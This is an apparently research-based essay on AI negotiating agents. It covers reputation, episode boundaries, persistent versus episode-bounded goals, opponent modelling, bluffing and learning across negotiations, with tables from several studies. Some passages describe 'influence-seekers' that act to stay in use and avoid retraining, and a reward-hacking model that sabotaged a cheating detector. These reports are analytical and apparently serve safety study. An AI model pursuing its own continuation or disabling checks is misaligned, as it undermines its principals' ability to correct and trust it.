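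An agent's *reputation* consists of other people's beliefs about it. The scripted seller that comes down from 60 by 3 each time acquires one as soon as two buyers compare their negotiations, and a third buyer will then wait for 48. The script has no objective beyond its next line, yet its past conduct costs its principal money. Reputation is part of the situation that carries over from one episode to the next, so it affects how much continuation value is at stake, but an episode-bounded agent ignores that value however large it is.

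Outsiders who see only an agent's conduct will also find it hard to tell whether its good reputation is the result of a long-term plan. An agent that never bluffs because of its training will become known as honest, and so will one that avoids bluffing to protect its reputation. The difference would show in the last deal before retirement, when only the agent protecting its reputation has a reason to start bluffing.

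### Whose long-run interest?

A principal nearly always cares about more than one deal. In Anthropic's office market, the employees who wanted their agents to be nice would see the people on the other side at work the following week, while the agents would have no further dealings with each other.

Suppose a principal tells the seller's agent to protect the relationship with a regular buyer. The principal could do this by adding 9 to the agent's payoff for any deal at 47 or below. The agent then sells at 47, as the patient seller in the first table did, because its payoff is 13 instead of 12. Its objective is still episode-bounded, since the principal has already estimated what the relationship is worth and the agent only maximises a payoff it can calculate within the negotiation.

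The principal could instead tell the agent to do whatever is best for the account over the next few years. The agent then has to forecast later sales and weigh them against this one, so its objective has the form of the long sum. This is the closest a delegate comes to having a persistent goal, but the principal can still withdraw the objective. If the principal changes the instruction to "get the best price today", a delegate holds out for 55. An agent that clearly understands the new instruction but keeps conceding is protecting the relationship for its own reasons.

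An agent that concedes so that it will be hired again is harder to classify. Suppose a buyer has offered 47 and holding out for 55 would succeed 60% of the time. Accepting is worth 4, and holding out is worth 0.6 × 12 = 7.2 on average. The agent accepts anyway, because its principal renews the contracts of agents that close deals. The principal would see a failed negotiation, but would not see that the agent might have got 55.

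There may be no goal behind this. Drexler describes algorithms as competing for their developers' approval, in the sense that developers keep some and discard others. He also expects systems of AI services to develop tendencies such as self-preservation from local incentives, without any agent planning for them, and calls these tendencies *tropisms*. If a vendor drops every version of its negotiator whose talks often break down, it will end up with one that settles early, even on the last day of its contract.

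Alternatively, the agent could be pursuing renewal itself. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* calls an AI system an *influence-seeker* if it chooses actions according to how much they will cause it to be selected, and contrasts it with a *reward-seeker*. Developers can tell the two apart by credibly offering high reward for something harmful or unproductive. A reward-seeker accepts, even knowing that the developers will then try to train the behaviour away, while an influence-seeker declines in order to stay in use. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes the classic reward-seeker as pursuing high reward on the current episode, and warns that considering only that type overlooks others that are at least comparably plausible.

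The influence-seeker has a persistent goal that its principal doesn't share. The *u* in the long sum stands for whatever the agent's objective counts, here staying in use. Pursuing that goal costs the principal an average of 3.2 per sale. The principal can test whether a negotiator is of this kind by truthfully telling it that its contract ends tonight whatever happens, then checking whether it still takes the 47. Evidence of such motives outside thought experiments is thin, although *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode* cites a model, deliberately built to cheat for reward, that sabotaged a cheating detector nobody would apply to it in that episode.

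### Where an episode ends

Both the definition and the test assume a boundary between one episode and the next. Carlsmith distinguishes two ways of drawing it. The *intuitive episode* is a natural-looking unit, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user, that developers have chosen to call an episode and that they reward at the end. The *incentivized episode* is the span of time after an action over which training actively punishes the model for failing to optimise. If training runs from January to July, that span can't exceed six months, because nothing that happens after July could have affected how the model was adjusted.

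A *beyond-episode goal*, in Carlsmith's terms, concerns outcomes after the incentivized episode, which is the span that training rewards. A *within-episode goal* doesn't, and it need not mention episodes at all, provided that in practice it gives no weight to what happens afterwards. He warns that what developers call an episode may differ from the span that training rewards. Suppose 1,000 agents each play 100 games of StarCraft, and the developers keep the one that did best in the final game. This selection favors losing early games if that helps with the last one, even if the developers call each game an episode. Similarly, a developer might train sellers on single sales and then keep whichever seller earned most over a simulated year of repeat customers. Krueger and colleagues weakened such pressure in their small game by rotating the programs through separate copies of it, so that the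 next program to arrive received the benefit of any cooperation.

This kind of mismatch can be deliberate. *Don't Lose the Thread* (2026) trains an agent for long tasks by dividing each task into episodes and giving every episode the reward for the whole task. An early episode that only collects facts gets full credit for an answer that comes several episodes later. The paper's rationale is that the early episodes prepare the later ones, but it acknowledges that there is not yet a principled way to judge what a single episode contributed.

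Carlsmith's distinction is also not the most important one for bargaining. He classifies goals by comparing them with what training rewarded, because he is worried about motives that training didn't directly call for. A seller trained on whole simulated years that takes 47 today to keep a customer has no beyond-episode goal in his sense, but it does have a goal that persists across negotiations, and today's buyer still gets the 8.

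The agent may also treat a negotiation as ending at a different point than its designer intended. Carlsmith points out that a model may measure time in steps or in words exchanged instead of dates. If a selling agent was trained on ten-turn sales that took seconds, it is unclear what it will treat as the end of a month-long email negotiation. Some goals have no time limit. Carlsmith's example is a model that has five minutes for a maths problem and may still care whether the problem gets solved after that. Similarly, an agent whose goal is to sell a particular bicycle could write to the buyer again a week after talks broke down, even if it had no interest in any other sale.

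The same agent can count as adapting within one negotiation or as pursuing a goal across several, depending on where one negotiation is taken to end. *TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026) simulates six countries that trade with one another for five years. The economy updates every quarter, and the countries negotiate tariffs and trade shares once every four quarters, for five rounds in total. Kong and colleagues count all 20 quarters as one episode.

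Kong and colleagues define each country's objective as the sum of the quarterly changes in an index of its economic health, with a discount factor of 1, so it equals the final index minus the starting one. Suppose a country starts at 55. One deal in the first round would raise the index to 60 by the end of the year and leave it at 62 after five years. Another would lower it to 52 by the end of the year and then raise it to 70 after five. An agent that cared only about the current round would sign the first deal, for a gain of 5 instead of a loss of 3. An agent with the five-year objective would sign the second, for a gain of 15 instead of 7. That agent has a persistent goal if an episode is one round of bargaining, but an episode-bounded objective if an episode is the whole five-year run.

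Their strongest agent also keeps records of past deals, profiles of the other countries and guidance on strategy from one five-year run to the next, while the underlying language model stays fixed. Its objective, however, covers only a single run. Nothing in the design would lead the agent to accept a poorer result in one run for a better one in the next.

An episode is therefore whatever a designer has decided to treat as one, and whether a goal is persistent depends on that decision. The test still has a definite answer once someone has stated the boundary, and two people who give different answers about the trade simulation are assuming different boundaries. In delegated bargaining, the end of the mandate is a better boundary than others, because that is when the principal can look at the results, change the instructions or find another agent. A principal who got 47 for a sale has grounds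 for complaint if they authorised only that sale, but not if they authorised a year of sales and a profitable return visit followed.

An agent that wants money over all time has a persistent goal however long an episode is, whereas an agent that cares only about the next five years is episode-bounded if the episode lasts five years. Drexler relies on this difference when he argues that the drives people fear in advanced AI, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources, help only with goals of indefinite scope and duration, while practical tasks are limited in both. A service that oversees many others may be an exception. *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) objects that such a service would probably need "arbitrarily long episodes" to carry out and monitor complex plans, and an episode of arbitrary length doesn't limit how long the service's goals last.

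Adaptivity also depends on where the episode boundary is drawn. In the trade simulation, a country may change its offers in year three because of what its partner did in year two. This is within-negotiation adaptivity if an episode is the whole five-year run, but cross-episode memory if an episode is a single round. Comparisons of adaptivity with persistent goals need to use the same boundary throughout. Otherwise, a concession made in year one for later gain can be counted twice, as a tactic within one five-year episode and as the result of a goal that spans five short ones.

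## How much adapting within one negotiation pays

Learning the other side's preferences during a negotiation improves an agent's results slightly on average and much more against certain opponents. Researchers have measured this benefit carefully, but they have measured the value of adjusting concessions only in combination with the rest of a bidding strategy, and have hardly measured the value of catching a bluff. Almost all the experiments treat each negotiation as a separate episode with its own payoff, so an agent with a goal beyond the current deal would have had no way to pursue it.

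In 2014 Baarslag and colleagues tested which part of a negotiating program most affects its payoff. They built an agent from every combination of 11 bidding strategies, 6 opponent models and 24 acceptance rules. The resulting 1,584 agents played 277,200 sessions, or 175 each. The choice of bidding strategy explained 58% of the variation in payoff, the acceptance rule 12% and the opponent model 4%. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average payoff was 0.69 for agents without an opponent model and 0.72 for agents with one.

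The 58% is a share of the differences in payoff among these particular agents, not the part of a negotiator's payoff that comes from good bidding, and it depends on which parts the agents were built from. Suppose an experimenter has two bidding strategies, which score 0.50 and 0.80, and builds each with and without an opponent model that adds 0.03. Among the four agents, bidding explains 99% of the variance and the model 1%. If the experimenter swaps the weak strategy for one that scores 0.78, bidding explains 31% and the model 69%, although the model still adds 0.03.

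The 58% doesn't measure adaptivity either. Some of the 11 strategies respond to the other side's offers and others concede by the clock, so a wide gap between two of them may come from two different fixed schedules. The 0.03 difference between agents with an opponent model and agents without one gives a rough estimate of the gain from one kind of adapting, about 4% of the payoff. Someone designing such a program in 2014 would have done better to start with the bidding strategy.

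### What the other side's preferences are worth

Baarslag, Hendrikx and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring the Performance of Online Opponent Models in Automated Bilateral Negotiation*, had already run a more direct test. In their 17,920 matches, the agent always conceded on a time-based schedule, at one of four speeds, and used its opponent model to choose among offers that were about equally good for itself. At each speed, the versions of the agent differed only in this model. One had no model, one knew the opponent's true preferences, and six started with no history or information about the opponent and learned its preferences from the offers during the match.

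The researchers ran every version under two kinds of deadline. In one, the match ended after three minutes, so time spent on the model left less time for bargaining. In the other, the clock stopped while the agent computed.

| Opponent model | Payoff, three-minute deadline | Average rounds played | Payoff, clock stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7125 | 7,352 | 0.7050 |
| Frequency model from the agent HardHeaded | 0.7260 | 7,218 | 0.7196 |
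| Smith's frequency model | 0.7156 | 4,745 | 0.7199 |
| Hindriks and Tykhonov's Bayesian model | 0.7077 | 4,836 | 0.7124 |
| Perfect knowledge | 0.7285 | 7,220 | 0.7235 |

Under the three-minute deadline, the best learned model, which counted the opponent's offers, gained 0.0135 (about 2%) over using no model. Perfect knowledge of the opponent's preferences gained 0.0160, so the learned model captured more than four-fifths of the possible gain. With the clock stopped, the best learned model was Smith's. The researchers report its gain as 0.0144, but their own averages give 0.0149.

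The third column shows how much each model slowed the agent down. An agent without a model got through more than 7,000 rounds, and using Smith's model or the Bayesian one cut that by about a third. With fewer rounds, the agent could try fewer possible deals on the other side. Smith's model lost most of its advantage this way, and the Bayesian model went from a gain of 0.0074 with the clock stopped to a loss of 0.0048 with it running, so an agent using it would have done better to ignore its opponent's preferences. Learning doesn't have to be this slow, since HardHeaded's model relies on much the same counting as Smith's and hardly slowed the agent down.

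An average gain of 2% hides large differences among opponents. The researchers used eight, of which five bargained hard and three gave way easily.

| Opponent | Gain from perfect knowledge | Gain from HardHeaded's frequency model |
|---|---|---|
| Holds out until the deadline | 0.0085 | 0.0085 |
| Concedes late | 0.0015 | 0.0013 |
| Concedes steadily | 0.0008 | −0.0002 |
| Concedes early | 0.0022 | 0.0019 |
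| Offers every possible deal, from its best to its worst | 0.0060 | 0.0060 |
| HardHeaded | 0.0015 | 0.0000 |
| IAMcrazyHaggler | 0.0399 | 0.0388 |
| Gahboninho | 0.0676 | 0.0515 |

The last three are ANAC competitors. Gahboninho and IAMcrazyHaggler account for 84% of the total gain in each column. According to the researchers, a tough opponent accepts few deals, so an agent that chooses badly among its own offers will miss them and have to concede more. An opponent that concedes on its own soon accepts something, however little the agent knows about it. HardHeaded is also tough, but it models its opponent, so it was probably already proposing deals that suited both sides, which left little to gain from a second model.

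Perfect knowledge was also worth more in larger negotiations. In the smallest scenarios, which included a laptop purchase with 27 possible deals, it was worth 0.001. Two negotiators can find a good laptop deal by chance in a few dozen offers. In the largest scenario, a travel plan with 188,160 possible deals, perfect knowledge was worth 0.041.

This is solid evidence, but only about using an opponent model to please the other side without worsening the agent's own outcome. An agent might also use what it learns to concede less, and this evidence would not measure any gain from that.

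Agents that talk can learn from statements as well as offers. In *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation*, Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026) had six agents, all running on GPT-4.1, negotiate the construction of a sports facility, with five issues to settle within 24 rounds. Of the 720 possible deals, only 21 were acceptable to at least five parties, including the two with a veto, and 3 were acceptable to all six. The researchers ran each method 500 times and counted how often all six agreed.

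| Method | Only the lead party models the others | Every party models the others |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting alone, no explicit model | 37% | 37% |
| Bayesian model, offers only | 45% | 56% |
| Bayesian model, offers and statements | 46% | 62% |
| Language model guesses the others' scores directly | 40% | 32% |

An explicit model of the offers helped a lot. The statements added 6 points when everyone used them, but almost nothing when only the lead party did. Better estimates did not reliably lead to better negotiating. The lead party's direct guesses were nearly as accurate as the best method's, with an average squared error of 163 against 159 (bottom row). The model that used only offers had the largest error, 189, but still produced far more agreements than guessing did.

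Konishi and colleagues measured agreement but not how the payoffs were divided. Understanding one another may well help six parties find the rare deal that suits them all, but a principal would also want to know whether its own agent gains by understanding the others. Researchers at Salesforce tested this in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*. A buyer and a seller negotiated ten terms of a car purchase, including price, delivery, colour and warranty. Depending on the condition, one side, both or neither received a ranked list of the other's priorities. Each condition had 100 negotiations. Payoffs were scaled so that 0 was a party's walk-away point and 1 was its ideal contract.

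| Who received the list | Buyer's payoff | Seller's payoff | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When only the seller knew what the buyer wanted, the buyer gained 0.069 and the seller lost 0.044. The buyer's gain is more than three times its standard error. The seller's loss is less than twice its standard error, so it could be due to chance, but nothing suggests that the seller profited from knowing what the buyer wanted.

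The agents identified the other side's priorities early in their written reasoning, and informed buyers were right about them more than 70% of the time by the middle of the negotiation. But when an agent moved towards what the other side wanted, it usually got nothing on its own priorities in return. Where the two sides preferred different options for the model, the interior, the warranty or the service package, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases. Sellers who conceded on the model or the interior got almost the same price as sellers who did not.

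The researchers then made both agents write down, before each offer, one thing to give up and one thing to demand in return. When both sides were informed, breakdowns rose from 13% to 20%, and the deals came no closer to the best ones available. The experiments used Qwen3-235B, with a replication on DeepSeek-R1, and neither was among the strongest models when the paper appeared in May 2026.

### Changing how much to ask for

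When only the price is negotiable, a seller has to decide how far to come down and when, and can use the buyer's behaviour as a guide. *Used Car Salesbots?* tested how well five language models do this, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The models bargained over groceries such as rice, bananas and soap for up to six rounds. In each round both sides named a price at the same time, and if the buyer's bid reached the seller's ask, they traded at the midpoint. Each model played 320 negotiations against itself, with both sides, one side or neither knowing the other's reservation price.

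With all five models, the party who knew the other's limit took less than half of the surplus, although bargaining theory predicts that it would take most.

| Model | Seller's share when only the seller is informed | Buyer's share when only the buyer is informed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28% | 35% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33% | 37% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41% | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 35% |

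The researchers attribute this to anchoring, the influence of the first number in a negotiation on later ones. The uninformed party opened with an extreme price, and the informed party conceded towards it even though it knew the other side's exact limit. The results of the Salesforce experiment are consistent with this. Across 123 deals for a sedan, the final price tracked the first price proposed and had little to do with how much either side cared about price.

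These agents adapted their offers to the other side's and lost money by doing so. Adapting within a negotiation can help or hurt, and an agent that lowers its price because the opening bid is low would do better to react less.

Training changed the results considerably. The same researchers used reinforcement learning to train a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on its share of the surplus in a single negotiation, with a reward of zero for no deal. When they first trained it as a buyer against an untrained seller that didn't know the buyer's limit, the buyer's share rose by 0.34 or 0.37, depending on the training method. Training the seller instead moved the price in its favour by 0.35 or 0.47 of the surplus. In the 0.47 case, the average price ended above the buyer's limit, so untrained buyers were paying more than the goods were worth to them.

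These gains can't be compared directly with those in the 2012 study, which measured payoff over many issues. Still, a third of the surplus is a large gain from bargaining better over a bag of rice. The result also counts against the claim that only an agent with interests of its own will bargain hard. The reward covered one negotiation, and no agent remembered earlier ones, so an objective limited to a single negotiation was enough to produce a much tougher negotiator.

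It is harder to say how much of the gain came from adapting. The opponent was always the same model, run with very little randomness, so a buyer might have beaten it by always bidding low. When the researchers trained one model to play both roles against itself, its messages stayed as bland as before, but its offers went past the other side's limit. These pairs closed fewer deals, and their combined payoff fell by as much as 0.14 of the surplus. A fixed hard line would produce this pattern, since it succeeds against an opponent that gives way but prevents deals when both sides take it.

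Measuring the effect of adapting alone would require two agents with the same average concession curve, only one of which responded to the opponent. None of the studies above made that comparison. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It tested 13 language-model agents and three simple agents that conceded at a fixed rate of 1%, 10% or 30%, each in the same 1,800 price negotiations. The counterpart was a program whose limit, urgency and temperament were known to the researchers but hidden from the agents. Some counterparts responded mostly to what the agent had just done, and others mostly to their own hidden constraints.

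Because the researchers wrote the counterpart, they can calculate the best possible policy against it and work out where an agent falls short. They run the agent unaided, then with the exact probabilities that a perfect reasoner would assign to the counterpart's hidden traits, then with the traits themselves. If the agent earns 8, 9 and 10 in these runs and the best policy earns 15, the agent lost 1 to poor inference, 1 to uncertainty that even a perfect reasoner would face, and 5 to acting poorly on what it knew. The loss from poor inference can be negative, meaning that the agent did worse with better beliefs, much as the informed sellers at Salesforce did.

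Zhang and colleagues found that the strongest models nearly always reached a deal when one was possible, but differed in how much surplus they took, how they used the counterpart's messages and how accurate their beliefs were. A principal who judges agents only by how often they reach a deal would miss most of these differences.

A language model may adapt better if it has more time to think. Hakimov, Bernard and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Thought*, switched the reasoning mode of several models on and off in three games, each played by two copies of the same model. In the first, the players divided a set of objects that they valued differently. In the second, they had to agree on which items to keep aboard a sinking balloon, and in the third they rearranged objects on two grids to make the grids match. The score, out of 100, combined the quality of the outcome with how often the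 players kept to the rules.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 61.1 | 92.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 61.4 | 90.5 |
| Claude 4 | 62.6 | 86.6 |
| Qwen-3 | 19.0 | 75.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B and its reasoning version | 35.7 | 15.1 |

For GPT-5, the 31.4 points came at almost four times the cost. This resembles the slow Bayesian program, although here the expense was usually worth it. But because two copies of the same model played each other, scores rose only when the pair did better, so they reflect cooperation and careful play more than bargaining advantage. In the object game in English, GPT-5 rose from 32.3 to 87.9 with extra reasoning, whereas Claude 4 scored 90.1 without it. Players got nothing if their final claims conflicted, so a model could gain many points by avoiding conflicts, without bargaining shrewdly.

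Hakimov and colleagues conclude that reasoning brings real strategic adaptation, but their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence on scores. They searched the models' first-turn reasoning for words such as "but" and "maybe" and counted how often a plan restarted or went in circles. An agent on its first turn has seen little or nothing of the other side's behaviour, so its reasoning can't show whether it changes tactics later.

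Other comparisons vary the agent's bargaining style and let the agent decide how to adapt. In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro and colleagues, 2025), a large competition, entrants wrote prompts for negotiating agents. The researchers used GPT-4.5 to score each prompt's dominance from 0 to 100, and they also rated its warmth. Agents with warmer prompts did better overall. Those with more dominant prompts took more of the value in the deals they reached, but dominance had no significant effect on other outcomes. Anthropic found no such advantage for an aggressive manner in its office market, but the agents there were trading with their owners' colleagues.

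*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compares 216 people, several leading language models and purpose-built Bayesian programs in the same multi-player games. The Bayesian programs made aggressive proposals that the others often rejected, and they took the most surplus. The language models made cautious, concessionary proposals and gained about as much as the people. A rejected proposal does little harm if there is time for another, and the proposer learns something from it about the other side's limit. An agent that offers only what others will surely accept doesn't learn what else they would have accepted.

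### Catching a bluff

To estimate how much a seller could gain by knowing when a buyer is lying, we can give the seller in the earlier example lie detectors of varying quality. Half the buyers have a budget of 53 and half have 63, while the seller's cost is 43. Buyers with 53 say "53 is my limit" 90% of the time, and those with 63 say it 60% of the time. The seller asks 62 when the detector flags the claim as false and 52 when it doesn't.

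| What the seller does | Average payoff per sale |
|---|---|
| Ignores the claim and always asks 62 | 9.5 |
| Weighs the claim by how often buyers bluff | 10.55 |
| Also catches 60% of bluffs but doubts 20% of honest buyers | 11.54 |
| Catches every bluff and never doubts an honest buyer | 13.55 |

The perfect detector adds 3 to the 10.55 that a seller earns by weighing the claim alone, a gain of 28%. The imperfect one adds only about 1, because each bluff it catches earns the seller an extra 10 but each honest buyer it doubts costs the seller a sale worth 9. Since honest claims are more common than bluffs here, the detector raises the seller's earnings only if it flags bluffs at more than 1.35 times the rate at which it flags honest claims. A seller who doubted claims at random would earn less than one who weighed the claim alone.

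An experiment measuring this would have to report both rates. It would need buyers who sometimes lie and sometimes tell the truth, and a record of which claims the seller's agent believed. Experiments on language models have so far met only some of these requirements.

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, GPT-5.2 read each transcript, knowing both sides' true limits, and rated the informed party's honesty and the uninformed party's credulity from 0 to 4, with 2 as neutral. When only one side knew the other's limit, its honesty averaged between 1.01 and 1.26. The agents seldom told outright lies, but they misled and held things back. In one negotiation where neither side knew the other's limit, a seller running on Claude Opus 4.7 misstated its cost twice, once naming a floor about a dollar above the real one. When only one side was informed, the other side's credulity averaged between 2.25 and 2.69,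 which is slightly too trusting. When neither side was informed, the OpenAI and Anthropic models were slightly sceptical.

A credulity score measures how trusting an agent is, but it doesn't show how often the agent was right. An agent that believed nobody would score 0, and it would catch every liar but wrongly distrust every honest trader. Nearly all the informed agents in this experiment were misleading, so there were few honest claims for an overly suspicious agent to wrongly reject. The ratings also came from a single model, which was one of the five being tested.

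The informed side gained nothing from its deceit, as it still ended up with less than half of the surplus. Results for the trained buyers also suggest that detecting deceit was not the main source of gains. In negotiations where neither side knew the other's limit, these buyers' share of the surplus rose by 0.10 to 0.14, even though they became slightly easier to fool (their credulity rose by about 0.11).

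Konishi and colleagues' preference model assumes that what the parties say is broadly true, so a bluff would count as evidence like any other statement. They suggest adding a weight that would fall when a speaker's words and offers disagree, but they haven't tested it. Some of Zhang and colleagues' programmed counterparts send messages that are a poor guide to their real temperament, which tests whether an agent can discount empty talk. But the messages never affect how the counterparts set their prices, so the programs aren't bluffing to gain anything.

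Labelling a negotiator's tactics is uncertain even after the negotiation has ended. *LLM Rationalis?* used GPT-4.1 to name the strategy behind each turn of a negotiation, and three people checked a sample. The people agreed with one another moderately well, scoring 0.67 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and the model's average agreement with them was 0.62. An agent that is still negotiating has to make the same judgement from only the turns so far.

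In theory, detecting bluffs could bring large gains, but nobody has shown that a language model achieves them. The poker programs Libratus and Pluribus beat professional players without trying to detect bluffs.

### When a fixed strategy is enough

A principal has some reason to save money by keeping a script. The three best agents in both the 2010 and 2011 ANAC competitions did not model their opponents' preferences, and they beat agents that did. Against opponents that concede on a schedule, perfect knowledge of those preferences was worth at most 0.0022. Language models that received the other side's priorities or reservation price often did worse than models that received neither. An agent that can't see a buyer's opening bid also can't drift towards it.

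The ANAC winners are weaker support than they seem, though. An agent without a preference model may still time its concessions in response to the other side's, and much of the 58% could come from how well it does that. The 2012 study concluded that those winners would probably have scored higher with a simple frequency model.

A script does nearly as well as adapting when the other side is going to give way anyway, or when there are so few possible deals that the parties will find a good one by trial. It does badly against opponents that stay tough. Against Gahboninho, an agent that ignored preferences gave up 0.068, more than 9% of the average payoff in those matches. A script also does badly when deals have many terms. When only 3 of 720 possible agreements suit everyone, as in the sports-facility negotiation, parties that don't work out what the others want will usually miss them.

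A fixed strategy does worst against an opponent that has practiced against it. Qwen3-8B's untrained seller responded to its buyer, but in much the same way every time, and a buyer trained against it took more than a third of the surplus from it. The buyer needed many practice negotiations to learn how, but it didn't need goals that lasted beyond each one.

A small average gain can also be worth having if the principal makes enough deals. A 2% gain matters little to an employee selling a folding bike, but a company that signs thousands of supply contracts a year would pay a good deal for it. That company would also meet suppliers that behave like Gahboninhos more than once. A supplier that held its price until the final day last spring will probably do it again, and an agent with no record of that negotiation has to discover the tactic again.

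## Learning from past negotiations without a goal that spans them

An agent can use a record of earlier deals to bargain better in the current one without caring about later ones. Suppose a supplier has sold a buyer the same part for 52, then 49, then 50, and its costs haven't changed. If the supplier never sells at a loss, its limit can't be above 49. A buyer who kept the three prices can open below 49 and needn't believe that the supplier's limit is 51. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), in which language models run a simulated business for a year, makes this part of the task. Each supplier keeps the same hidden limit throughout, so the best price an agent has won is an upper bound on that limit, and later deals can only lower the bound. The benchmark doesn't show agents their closed deals again, so they have to keep their own price history. The bound is a worse guide when a dishonest supplier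 has deliberately inflated its limit.

A negotiation can yield useful information even if nobody held it for that purpose. In the bluffing example, the seller has a cost of 43 and the buyer's budget is equally likely to be 53 or 63. The best single price is 62, which earns 9.5 on average. If the buyer accepts, the budget is 63, and if the buyer walks away, it is 53. Suppose the buyer isn't pretending to be poor and comes back next month with the same budget. A seller who has forgotten the first meeting asks 62 again and earns 9.5 on average, while a seller who remembers it asks 62 if the budget is 63 and 52 if it is 53, and earns 0.5 × 19 + 0.5 × 9 = 14 on average.

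The seller gains the extra 4.5 from information it got in the first month. It gave up nothing to get that information, because 62 was the best price for that sale anyway. In the second month, the seller again maximises the price minus 43, without a persistent goal.

### Fictitious play

Liu and colleagues argue that a negotiator should learn across episodes because no single policy is best against every opponent. A negotiator that meets the same opponent repeatedly can try different messages and keep the one that works. Trying every possible sentence would take too long, but real opponents have broader habits that the negotiator can detect sooner.

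*Fictitious play*, which dates from 1951, is a simple way to learn such habits. In each episode, the agent uses the record to form a belief about the opponent, then makes the best response to that belief. If the opponent has taken an action *k* times in the *t* − 1 episodes so far, the agent assumes the opponent will take it in episode *t* with probability *k*/(*t* − 1).

Suppose each month a seller with a cost of 43 sets a price of either 52 or 62. Without seeing the price, the buyer decides to pay at most 52 or at most 62, and then both reveal their choices. A price of 52 earns the seller 9 either way, while 62 earns either 19 or nothing. If the buyer was willing to pay 62 in three of the first ten months, the seller expects 62 to earn 0.3 × 19 = 5.7 and chooses 52. If the count reaches 11 months out of 20, the seller expects 62 to earn 0.55 × 19 = 10.45 and switches to it. The seller uses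 the record of every past month to choose the price with the highest expected profit for the current month, without considering later months.

A buyer with the same record could predict the seller's next price and refuse to pay 62 in exactly the months the seller was about to post it. Liu and colleagues therefore use a *smooth* version, in which the agent adds a little random noise to each estimated payoff before choosing. The noise shrinks in proportion to 1/√*t* as the record grows.

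The smooth version comes with a guarantee about *regret*. To calculate regret after *T* episodes, take what the best single policy would have earned against everything the opponent actually did, and subtract what the agent earned. Liu and colleagues show that expected regret grows no faster than √*T*, even if the opponent keeps changing its behaviour. If regret were exactly 10√*T*, the agent would be behind by these amounts:

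| Episodes | Total regret | Regret per episode |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 50 | 2 |
| 100 | 100 | 1 |
| 2,500 | 500 | 0.2 |

The total shortfall keeps growing, but the average shrinks towards zero. Against an opponent who never changes, the agent's average payoff therefore approaches the best possible. An agent can improve steadily over a long series of negotiations even though, apart from the noise, each choice maximises its estimate of the current payoff.

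The guarantee has two weaknesses. Against an opponent who changes a lot, even the best single policy may earn little, so an agent that matches it may earn little too. The comparison with that policy also treats the opponent's moves as fixed, ignoring how the opponent might have responded to different offers. An agent with a persistent goal might earn more by taking those responses into account.

### Simulating the opponent before making an offer

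Fictitious play counts repeated actions, which doesn't work in a conversation because buyers seldom use the same sentence twice. An agent also can't compare every message it might send. Liu and colleagues replace both steps with language models. On each turn, the agent's model drafts five messages, each following a different strategy. A second model reads the transcripts of earlier episodes, summarises how this opponent tends to behave and then plays the opponent. For each draft, the two models act out the rest of the negotiation. The agent sends the draft with the highest simulated payoff. Neither model's parameters change.

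The method depends on how accurately it simulates the opponent, but small errors have a limited effect. Liu and colleagues prove that the errors add up across the opponent's remaining turns rather than multiply. On turn two of a ten-turn sale, the opponent has four replies left. If the simulation's probabilities for each reply are off by at most 0.02, its estimate of a strategy's payoff is off by at most 0.08 of the maximum, or 1.6 if the maximum is 20.

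They tested the method in the 43/63 sale against an opponent running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table gives the average gain over the same model without any of these additions. The middle column is for an agent that drafted five messages and judged them itself, without simulating anything.

| Agent's model and role | Extra reasoning | Five drafts, own judgement | Five drafts, simulated opponent |
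|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, buyer | +2.02 | +0.68 | +3.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, seller | −1.47 | +2.06 | +2.80 |
| Qwen3, buyer | −0.42 | +4.06 | +10.04 |
| Qwen3, seller | +11.18 | +18.10 | +18.54 |
| Llama 3.3, buyer | not available | −1.82 | +4.80 |
| Llama 3.3, seller | not available | +10.64 | +14.74 |

Liu and colleagues don't give a unit for these gains. If they were in money, 18.54 would be nearly the whole surplus of 20, so they may be percentages of it, and they are more useful for comparing methods than for judging how much the agents earned. Simulation did best in every row, but not always by a meaningful amount. For the Qwen seller, it beat the agent's own judgement by 0.44, with an uncertainty of about 2 on each figure, so nearly all of simulation's gain came from drafting several messages. With Gemini as the agent's model and other models as opponents, simulation gained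 between 5.43 and 6.94 for buyers and between 4.07 and 5.23 for sellers.

Liu and colleagues also used a game in which two agents swap resources that they value differently, so a good trade helps both. Simulation had the best average in five of six comparisons in this game, and the two agents together did best when both used it.

Simulation requires much more text processing. With Gemini, drafting four messages per turn took about 11 times as much as the plain model and gained 12.13. Drafting ten took about 29 times as much and gained 12.73.

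Every agent in these comparisons, including the plain model, could see the earlier episodes, so the gains measure the combined value of using that record well and searching harder in the current sale, not the value of having the record. Two other results suggest that the record contributed. As episodes accumulated, the simulated opponent became better at picking the draft that would do best against the real one. The method also kept its lead when Liu and colleagues drew a new limit for the other side in every episode, so the agent can't simply have memorised that the seller's cost was 43.

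Showing a model its history had much less effect. Liu and colleagues had two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash play 20 episodes for each of the 49 pairings of seven sets of instructions. Before each episode, they gave the model a list of past prices and payoffs and asked it to reflect on them and improve. In most pairings, its average payoff in the last five episodes was about the same as in the first five.

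The models may still have learned something, because two agents that learn equally fast will keep the same shares in a sale with a fixed surplus. But the simulating agent improved against opponents that also had the full history, so the plain model missed useful information in the record. Newer models may make better use of a transcript alone.

### A copy that forgets

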